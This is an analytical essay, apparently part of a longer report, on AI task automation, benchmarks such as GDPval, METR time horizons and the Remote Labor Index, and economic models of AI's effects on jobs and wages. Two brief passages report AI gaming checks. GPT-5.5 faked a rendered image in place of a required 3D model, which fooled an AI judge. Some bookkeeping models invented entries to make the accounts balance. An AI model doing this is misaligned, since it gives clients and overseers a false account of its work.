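The best-known exposure index comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They had both people and GPT-4 label about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. About 15% of tasks met this test with a chatbot alone, and 47% to 56% did assuming companies would also build suitable software around the model. About 19% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed.

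The index treats a task that AI finishes alone the same as one where AI writes a draft and a person corrects it. It also ignores cost and whether the software exists yet. In March 2026 two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compared the theoretical figures with how people were using Anthropic's models. In computer and mathematical jobs, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but actual use covered only 33%. They had data only on Anthropic's users, so the true gap was smaller.

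### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals wrote based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including accountant, lawyer, nurse and estate agent. The AI gets the instructions and files for each task and produces a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts in the same occupation then compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which.

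When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% in December, a result Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Newer models also need fewer steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra took 24 per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

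But in GDPval, somebody has already decided what needs doing, described it clearly and collected the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, though they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for even a very high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

### Projects that a client would accept

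The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. It uses 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, these projects took over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work.

The best AI completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The autumn's models, which are considerably better on other tests, have no published score.

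The gap between a success rate of 83% on one test and 16% on another probably has more to do with the kind of work than with its length. The freelance projects are longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Many of the projects involve 3D models, architecture, animation or video, for which the AI has to operate graphical software and see whether the result looks right. In one project, Claude Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the prongs were so crude that a client would still have rejected it. Few accountants or paralegals do work like this, so the index probably understates how much of an ordinary office job AI can do.

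Failed attempts also raise the cost of getting acceptable work from AI. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If every attempt had used the whole budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the freelancers charged on average. A buyer who knew in advance which projects suited AI would pay far less.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR measures how long a task AI can do, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take, then has the AI attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 40-hour horizon means the AI would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a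 person a working week. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person.

The horizon has grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months.

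The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single figure. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and was using estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that differences between the people METR timed could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling time. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

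An employer would want a success rate above 50%. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only about 25 minutes at 80%. If the newest models have a similar ratio, a 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

METR's new tests also include work that a computer cannot mark, and AI did worse on it. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train AI heavily on coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Office work includes some tasks that software can check, such as reconciling accounts, and many others where people learn only months later whether a decision was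 good.

### Use at work

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that said they used AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in the autumn of 2023 to almost 10% in August 2025. The bureau then began to ask whether businesses used AI in any part of their work, and by the end of 2025 about 18% said yes. The survey counts each business equally, whatever its size, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher. When the polling company Gallup asked American employees in late 2025, about 12% used AI at work every day, 26% used it at least a few times a week, and about half never used it.

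Those figures are a year old and certainly too low now, given how fast AI companies' revenue has grown since. They are also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because they count both someone who has a chatbot polish one email a week and a programmer whose agents write nearly all the code as users. Most businesses had access to much the same models as Anthropic but had AI write far less of their code, so most of the difference came from how they organised the work.

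### Mistakes on easy questions

One reason for caution is that AI still occasionally fails at things most people find simple. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how consistently models get easy questions right. They wrote 136 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. They gave every model six tries at each version, then calculated how often it would answer correctly on all 16 tries if it had four at each version.

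| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

This weakness is shrinking fast. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short on 45.8% of the question sets, GPT-6 Astra on 16.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 7.6%. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market in early September, so the latest improvement, which cut failures by more than half, took less than three months.

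The scores are lower than they would be on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven earlier models got wrong. None of the models in the table was among those seven, but they may share some of the same weaknesses. The human testers, who had only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, got 90.8% of the original questions right. That is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra did on a single try, but nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

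Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The nine best models answered 83% to 97% of the text-only questions correctly on all 16 tries. This favours AI in jobs that consist mostly of text and numbers, although those jobs can also involve images, such as scanned receipts and charts.

The pattern of errors matters as much as the number. When one of the better models failed on a set of four versions, it usually failed on just one, so a model that handled three similar invoices correctly could still get a fourth wrong. About 40% of the failures were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, which a reviewer can easily overlook. Models also sometimes gave the standard answer to a familiar puzzle when a key detail had changed. A similar mistake would matter in contract review, where a paralegal's job is largely to notice the one clause that differs from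 the usual wording.

### The cost of checking

If someone has to check the AI's work, the checking limits how much time AI can save. OpenAI's researchers estimated that a GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and that reviewing a finished version took 109. Suppose a professional reviews each AI version and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. AI works fast enough that its own time hardly matters, so the average task takes

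109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes

where *w* is the share of the AI's work that is good enough.

| Share good enough | Average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 355 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 71% (GPT-5.2) | 226 minutes | 1.8 times |
| 83% (GPT-5.4) | 178 minutes | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 109 minutes | 3.7 times |

A professional who checked all of an AI's work would be only 3.7 times as fast, even if the AI made no mistakes. The large savings come when an employer stops checking, or checks only a sample. Raising the AI's reliability from 83% to 100% saves 69 minutes per task, and another 109 minutes if the employer trusts the results enough to skip the review.

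Using a second AI to check the work has worked poorly so far on difficult projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its scores matched those of human judges on older models. But it passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. To discover this, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, which AI was still bad at.

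### Context, long projects and responsibility

Workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late and why last year's budget was wrong. METR gives its human testers little background, so its time horizons reflect how long tasks would take a new hire or outside contractor. Someone who already knows the company would finish sooner. Employers can narrow this gap by giving AI access to emails, files and past decisions, but much of what workers know isn't recorded.

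Small mistakes add up over long projects. If AI gets each step right 97.8% of the time and nothing catches the errors, it completes a 20-step job correctly only 64% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 90%. In mid-2025 the accounting start-up Penrose had several models keep a real company's books month after month. The best did well at first, but their errors carried over into later months, and some models invented entries to make the accounts balance. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones are better at detecting their own mistakes.

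Even as models improve, someone still has to be responsible for the work. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm, which had used AI for part of a government report, had to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited papers that did not exist. Clients pay professional firms partly so that someone is liable for mistakes. An AI cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so a person or company has to take on that risk and will usually want to check the work first.

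### An accountant's month

Accountants are among the most exposed workers. In the 2023 index, GPT-4 labelled all their tasks as exposed, assuming suitable software. The table sorts the main tasks of an in-house accountant at a medium-sized company by what current AI could reasonably do. The sorting is a judgement based on the evidence above, and a cautious employer would move some tasks down.

| Task | What AI can do | Reason |
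|---|---|---|
| Match bank payments to the company's records | Alone | The totals show when something is wrong |
| Assign routine invoices to the right accounts | Alone, below a set amount | Mistakes are cheap to correct |
| Remind customers about unpaid bills | Alone | The wording is standard |
| Prepare month-end entries | With checking | Errors carry over into later months |
| Draft the tax return | With checking | The company is liable for mistakes |
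| Explain why costs exceeded the budget | With checking | The reason may not be in the files |
| Decide whether a struggling customer will pay | Not yet | This takes judgement and knowledge of the customer |
| Get a manager to admit that a sale fell through | No | It depends on trust and authority |
| Count the stock in the warehouse | No | It is physical work |
| Approve the accounts and answer to the auditors | No | A person has to be responsible |

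The tasks AI can do alone are mostly ones where errors do little harm or become obvious without checking. The tasks it cannot do are a small share of the total, but they may be the ones the employer values most.

Suppose the accountant works 160 hours a month, with 50 hours on tasks that AI can do alone, 70 on tasks that need checking, and 40 on everything else. If AI makes the checked tasks 2.3 times as fast, as in the GDPval calculation, they take about 30 hours, and the month's work takes about 70. If the employer insists on checking everything AI does, the month's work takes about 92 hours. AI would save 43% to 56% of the accountant's time, although the 2023 index counted 100% of the tasks as exposed.

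## When does automating tasks eliminate jobs?

If accountants finish a month's work in half the time, their employer can keep half of them, or keep them all and ask for twice as much work. Premise B4 is that employers will mostly cut staff, because demand for the work will not grow enough as it gets cheaper. Premise B5 is that the workers who lose their jobs will not soon find others. Economists have a standard model for both questions, but its predictions depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured well for AI.

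### Displacement, cheaper work and new tasks

In a version of the model published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, employers no longer need people for it, which is the displacement effect. Costs also fall, so customers buy more of the product or spend their savings on something else, and both create work in the tasks that people still do. Over time, new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

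In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always reduces workers' share of income, and it may reduce demand for workers even as it raises productivity. New tasks raise both workers' share and the demand for them. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but appeared only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017.

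A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can harm workers more than one that is much cheaper. It displaces just as many of them but hardly lowers prices, so it creates little work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies".

### A job that is 90% automated

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a job at almost no cost, and people do the other 10%. Each worker can then produce ten times as much. If wages stay the same and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to a tenth of what it was.

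The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays the same all the way down, sales grow by a factor of 10 to the power of the elasticity. Each sale needs a tenth of the labour, so the labour needed changes by a factor of

10^(elasticity − 1)

The first two columns of results in the table show this case. The second-to-last column assumes that AI costs 90% as much as the people it replaces. The last column assumes that AI is almost free, but that labour made up only half of the original price, with rent and materials making up the rest.

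| Elasticity | Sales, AI almost free | Labour needed, AI almost free | Labour needed, AI only 10% cheaper than people | Labour needed, other costs are half the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Down 68% | Down 90% | Down 87% |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged | Down 89% | Down 82% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | Up to 3.2 times | Down 88% | Down 75% |

An elasticity above 1 therefore protects jobs only if the price falls by about the same proportion as the labour needed per unit. If AI saves little money, if labour is a small part of the price, or if a dominant AI supplier keeps most of the saving, employers need far fewer people even when customers respond strongly to lower prices.

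When office work gets cheaper, demand will probably grow much more for some kinds than for others. People don't file more tax returns when filing gets cheaper. But lower prices could increase demand for legal work and software, because many people who need a lawyer cannot afford one and most small businesses want more software than they can pay for. Demand can also grow less in response to lower prices once people have enough of a product. The economist James Bessen found that machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew. People had owned so few clothes that they bought far more when the price fell. Once they had enough, further improvements reduced employment.

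### Amodei's appeal to Jevons

In May 2026 Amodei used this reasoning to explain how office work might survive. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that part expands until it fills their time and makes them ten times as productive. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei credited the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok and referred to the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in the nineteenth century that Britain's coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, had argued in a note quoted by Fortune (2026) that the same was happening to legal, consulting and financial services.

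The Jevons paradox occurs when the elasticity of demand is above 1, but it does not show that any particular service has an elasticity that high. Fortune points out that the paradox requires new demand, which steam engines created by opening up entirely new uses for coal. When the paradox is applied to jobs, workers correspond to coal. More efficient engines increased the demand for coal because they still ran on it, and demand would not have risen if they had switched to another fuel.

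Amodei added that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies", and that such strain on the economy could cause a big disruption. Speed matters because customers take time to find new uses for something that has become cheaper. Suppose the elasticity of demand for legal advice is 0.5 in the first few years and eventually reaches 1.5. If productivity rises tenfold within three years, law firms will at first need 68% fewer people than they started with, and eventually about three times as many. If the same rise takes twenty years, or about 12% a year, demand has time to adjust and employment may never fall. The eventual growth in jobs does little for a junior lawyer who has to change careers in the third year.

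### The last tenth

The reassuring part of the argument depends on AI being unable to do some part of the job. If AI does 99% of the job and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, each worker produces a hundred times as much and employers need ten times as much labour as before. At 99.9%, they need about 32 times as much. At 100%, they need none, because extra sales no longer take up anyone's time.

Growing employment in a partly automated occupation is therefore poor evidence that the occupation is safe, because employment could keep growing until shortly before AI learned the last task. In practice, the jobs would disappear less abruptly. Some employers adopt technology years after others, and demand would stop growing earlier, since at 99% automation the example requires customers to buy a thousand times as much as before.

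People whose jobs were fully automated could still take other jobs, as long as AI could not do every job. Working out what happens to pay when AI can do nearly all jobs requires looking at the whole economy.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends the task model to the point where machines can do every task. It assumes that tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. Any task that machines cannot yet do is then a bottleneck, and the work of the people who do it becomes more valuable as machines do more of the other tasks.

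The table gives the wage, relative to an economy without machines, in a simplified version of their model. In this version, people and machines are equally good at any task machines can do, all the machines together can do three times as much work as the entire workforce, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The last column gives the wage with three times as many machines.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage, machines equal to 3 workforces | Wage, machines equal to 9 workforces |
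|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because of the bottlenecks. But displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until people are no longer scarce there. Some then have to compete with machines directly, and no employer will pay them more than a machine costs. This happens when 75% of tasks are automated with the smaller stock of machines, and 90% with the larger stock. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Building more machines helps workers as long as some tasks still need people, but doesn't affect the wage after that.

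Their simulations give four outcomes. If machines automate a constant share of the remaining tasks in each period, some tasks always remain, and wages rise at about the pace of the past century. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later summary of the results, explains that if full automation takes 20 years, wages grow at first and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse much sooner. Output grows about ten times as fast in these two cases as in the first. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large share of work, such as office work, but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has made labour scarce again.

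The recovery in the fourth case depends on the remaining tasks staying hard enough for long enough, which nobody can know in advance. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce land or minerals would worsen the outlook for wages, while AI that speeds up innovation would improve it.

### Scarce compute and comparative advantage

Many people argue that humans would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose AI is a hundred times as good as a person at chemistry and ten times as good at bookkeeping. While chips are scarce, it makes sense to use them for chemistry and leave the bookkeeping to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain why a country can gain from trade even if its partner makes every product more efficiently.

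*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows that people would still earn something after AGI, because their work frees chips for other uses. But by the same reasoning, they can't earn more than the cost of the computing needed to do their work. If the computing for an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $40, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $40 an hour, and if that cost falls to $4, the most a bookkeeper can earn falls to $4 an hour too.

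Restrepo also explains why people would not remain the only ones doing bookkeeping. As the supply of chips grew, the economy would have more and more chemistry but the same amount of bookkeeping. If growth depended on bookkeeping, its price would rise until it was worth using chips for that too. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, because when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it may produce both goods, and its costs then determine the price of each. People would keep jobs, but their wages would depend on the cost of computing and no longer rise with the economy.

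Restrepo concludes that workers' share of income would approach zero in the long run. By his figures, this could take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times as much capacity as the world's computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain, computing capacity would have to double at least 16 times to match humanity's. But the estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023, and a specialised program can need far less computing than a brain. The ceiling on a bookkeeper's pay depends only on what it costs to have a computer do the bookkeeping, so it could fall long before computers matched the capacity of all human brains.

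Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it. They could always set up an area without AGI and work as before, so the market must pay them at least what they would earn there. This offers limited reassurance because the proof starts from an economy in which people do all the work, and machines have already raised wages well above that level. In the table above, the wage likewise falls from 4.0 to 1.0 without dropping below where it began. The proof also fails if land or energy is scarce, since the area without AGI would have to compete for them. Restrepo thinks AGI would help increase the supply of both. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

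How quickly automation happens depends on what holds it back. If chips are scarce, employers automate each task gradually as computing becomes affordable, and workers have time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful but AI can't yet do a task, automation comes suddenly once AI learns it. Workers with skills AI still lacks then earn a large premium until AI learns the last task they can do.

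### Would customers insist on people?

People might keep some work because customers want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests and judges as examples. If there were enough such jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing even after machines could do everything.

Restrepo is more sceptical. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI had the skills of the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired, or would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because a machine had made it. He treats a preference for people as an extra cost that enough computing could overcome. He says people might keep doing some work, such as hospitality and the arts, because growth does not depend on it and replacing them is not worth the computing power. But the pay for that work would have to stay below the cost of automating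 it.

They disagree about wages mainly because they disagree about whether customers who prefer a human would accept a machine if it were cheap enough. If a restaurant's guests will pay at most 20% more for a human waiter, a cheap enough robot will still replace the waiter. A robot can't replace a judge at any price if the law requires a human, and judges' pay could rise with everyone else's income. Most office work looks more like the waiter's, because few people care who reconciled the accounts as long as the accounts are correct and someone is liable for them.

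### Which expertise loses value

The argument so far assumes that workers are interchangeable. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson ask how automating part of an occupation affects workers with different skills. They compare two kinds of American clerk who both did a lot of routine work about 40 years ago.

| Occupation | What computers took over | Change in wages | Change in employment |
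|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic | Up 39% | Down 32% |
| Inventory clerks | Difficult tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices | Down 13% | Up 175% |

The accounting clerks who remained spent more time on difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, so those who could were worth more to employers. The inventory clerks were left mainly with counting and stocking shelves. More people could do that work, so employment grew and wages fell. Two occupations with equally high scores on an exposure index can therefore change in opposite ways.

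Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the words in a task's description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a large change, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. Demand also affected wages and employment. For example, online shopping created many warehouse jobs, so easier work explains only part of the growth in the number of inventory clerks.

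The same task can be expert work for one person and a chore for another, as basic coding is for junior and senior programmers. AI that does basic coding well frees senior programmers for harder problems, but it also takes over much of the work junior programmers are hired to do. This is one reason to expect entry-level workers to lose out first, as Amodei predicted, even if their profession as a whole does well.

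Past automation is a less certain guide to AI than to earlier software. Older programs could only follow written rules, so they could not replicate expertise that people have but cannot explain. AI learns from examples, so it can acquire some of that expertise. Autor and Thompson expect new kinds of expertise to appear, as they did when web design became an occupation, but the people who gain are seldom the ones who lost. They also consider a future in which machines make human expertise worthless, in which case it would not matter whether AI began with the easy tasks or the hard ones.

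### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 Anthropic published a model that estimates many of these effects for the United States up to 2030. *What will our economic future look like?* introduces the model with the example of a nurse's working day. AI might chart a patient's vital signs by itself and help draft discharge instructions. The nurse would still bathe patients, and might take on a new task, such as checking how well an AI decides which patients are most urgent.

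Korinek and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole economy. They first multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by how often people use AI for them. Some of this use automates the task, and the rest helps a worker do it faster. They then add any new tasks and calculate how many workers employers want in "cognitive" occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. Displaced workers whom employers no longer want in these occupations have to look for other jobs, mostly in occupations that AI does not affect.

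| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
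| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the model's extreme scenario, NPR (2026) reports, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. These figures fit the table. About 62% of workers are in cognitive occupations, and 21.5% of those is about 13% of all workers. Unemployment rises by about 8 percentage points, so roughly 5% of workers have moved to other jobs.

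Only the extreme scenario matches Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely each scenario is. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and put each person's answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment at 4.6%.

Moving to a new job is hard because the open jobs are in different fields. In the past, only about 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who found work took a job outside the cognitive group, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that moving becomes even harder when many people try at once.

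Whether automation eliminates jobs or cuts pay depends largely on how quickly wages adjust. The next table shows the extreme scenario under three assumptions.

| How quickly cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wages compared with no AI | Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% |
| Halfway in one year (main case) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% |
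| Halfway in about seven years | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% |

If wages fell immediately, nearly everyone would keep an office job but earn a little over half of what they would have earned otherwise. The unemployment rate would look normal, and a forecast that counted only lost jobs would miss the fall in pay.

### Assumptions behind the job losses

The results also depend on how many new tasks appear. In the extreme scenario none do, and by the model's formula employers would want about 23% fewer cognitive workers in 2030, after everyone had had time to move. If new tasks appeared at half the rate of automation, as they did from 1987 to 2017, the reduction would be about 10%. Nobody knows what the rate will be, and AI might do many of the new tasks itself.

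Korinek and colleagues largely assume premise B4. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so when AI makes a worker faster at a task, extra demand absorbs only half the time saved. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Some economists who reviewed the model questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

The model leaves out robots, which is why wages for manual work rise by a third in the extreme scenario. With good robots, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. The model also leaves out the possibility that people who lose their income stop spending, which puts others out of work. Its two groups of workers are very broad. Anthropic mentions nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into, but the technical report classifies registered nurses as cognitive workers.

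### Why the estimates are so far apart

Acemoglu's own forecast is among the lowest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most about 0.7% over ten years. He reasoned that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that employers could profitably automate about 23% of those within a decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on each at about 14%, and multiplying the two gives roughly 0.7%.

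Anthropic's model uses nearly the same arithmetic. Productivity rises by roughly the share of tasks done with AI multiplied by the saving on each task and by labour's 60% share of income. The modest scenario also gives a gain of 0.7%, though by 2030, and the extreme one gives about 13%. Most of the difference comes from the share of tasks, which is 7.5 times as large in the extreme scenario, while the saving per task is 2.7 times as large.

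Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision and the savings from experiments with early chatbots. Newer AI can do longer tasks at lower cost, so both figures are probably too low. A small effect on productivity also would not guarantee a small effect on jobs. In one variant of Anthropic's model, AI is no more capable than in the substantial scenario, but it automates nearly every task it affects and creates no new ones, and investment responds slowly. GDP ends up 7.2% higher, yet workers' total income falls.

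The share of tasks done with AI is also the easiest of these numbers to track. Korinek and colleagues estimate that it was about 1.4% in mid-2026, which they consider conservative. The share would have to grow by about 35% a year to reach its 2030 value in the modest scenario, 85% in the substantial one and 140% in the extreme one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by at least 200% in both 2024 and 2025. That growth cannot continue for long, and revenue is an imperfect measure because customers may be paying for better models or longer computations on the same tasks. Still, the revenue growth suggests that the modest scenario is too slow, at least for how much work AI does. The number of jobs eliminated depends as much on new tasks, prices and wages.

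## What do the employment data show so far?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists have almost four years of data from when AI could do some office work. Total employment in the United States has kept growing, and the unemployment rate shows no clear effect of AI. But employers have been hiring fewer young people into the jobs that AI affects most. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

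### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American firms, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups using the exposure index from *GPTs are GPTs*, then compared people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

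From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 instead of 110, on an index that started at 100). Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

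The gap has widened, though more slowly than the headline figures suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a relative decline of 13% in the first version of their paper, in August 2025, and raised it to 16% that November. Both estimates came from a model that adjusts for changes affecting a whole firm, whereas the 19% comes from simply comparing growth rates. Measured the same way as the 19%, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

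A large effect on young workers can leave total employment almost unchanged. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removed only about 0.6% of jobs in the sample. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

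The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task for them. For each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, employment grew about 10 percentage points less among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points less among people in their late twenties, and under 1 point less among those over 40. Employment of young workers did not fall in this way where people mostly use Claude to help them work, and employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

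Pay has hardly changed, with base salaries moving in much the same way in exposed and unexposed jobs. These figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work. In Anthropic's scenarios, automation eliminates more jobs when wages adjust slowly, and the payroll data so far look like that case.

### Could something else have caused the gap?

Several other changes affected office work at about the same time. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Near-zero rates had encouraged employers to hire heavily, and Quartz (2026) describes the white-collar slump as a correction of that boom. A 2022 tax change stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive. Remote work also spread, and jobs that people can do from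 home may be easier to send abroad.

The table shows how the Stanford estimate changes after adjusting for some of these factors. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in employment growth since November 2022 between workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and those in the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
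|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap in these estimates, because the occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, where AI exposure is low. The measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. However, the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

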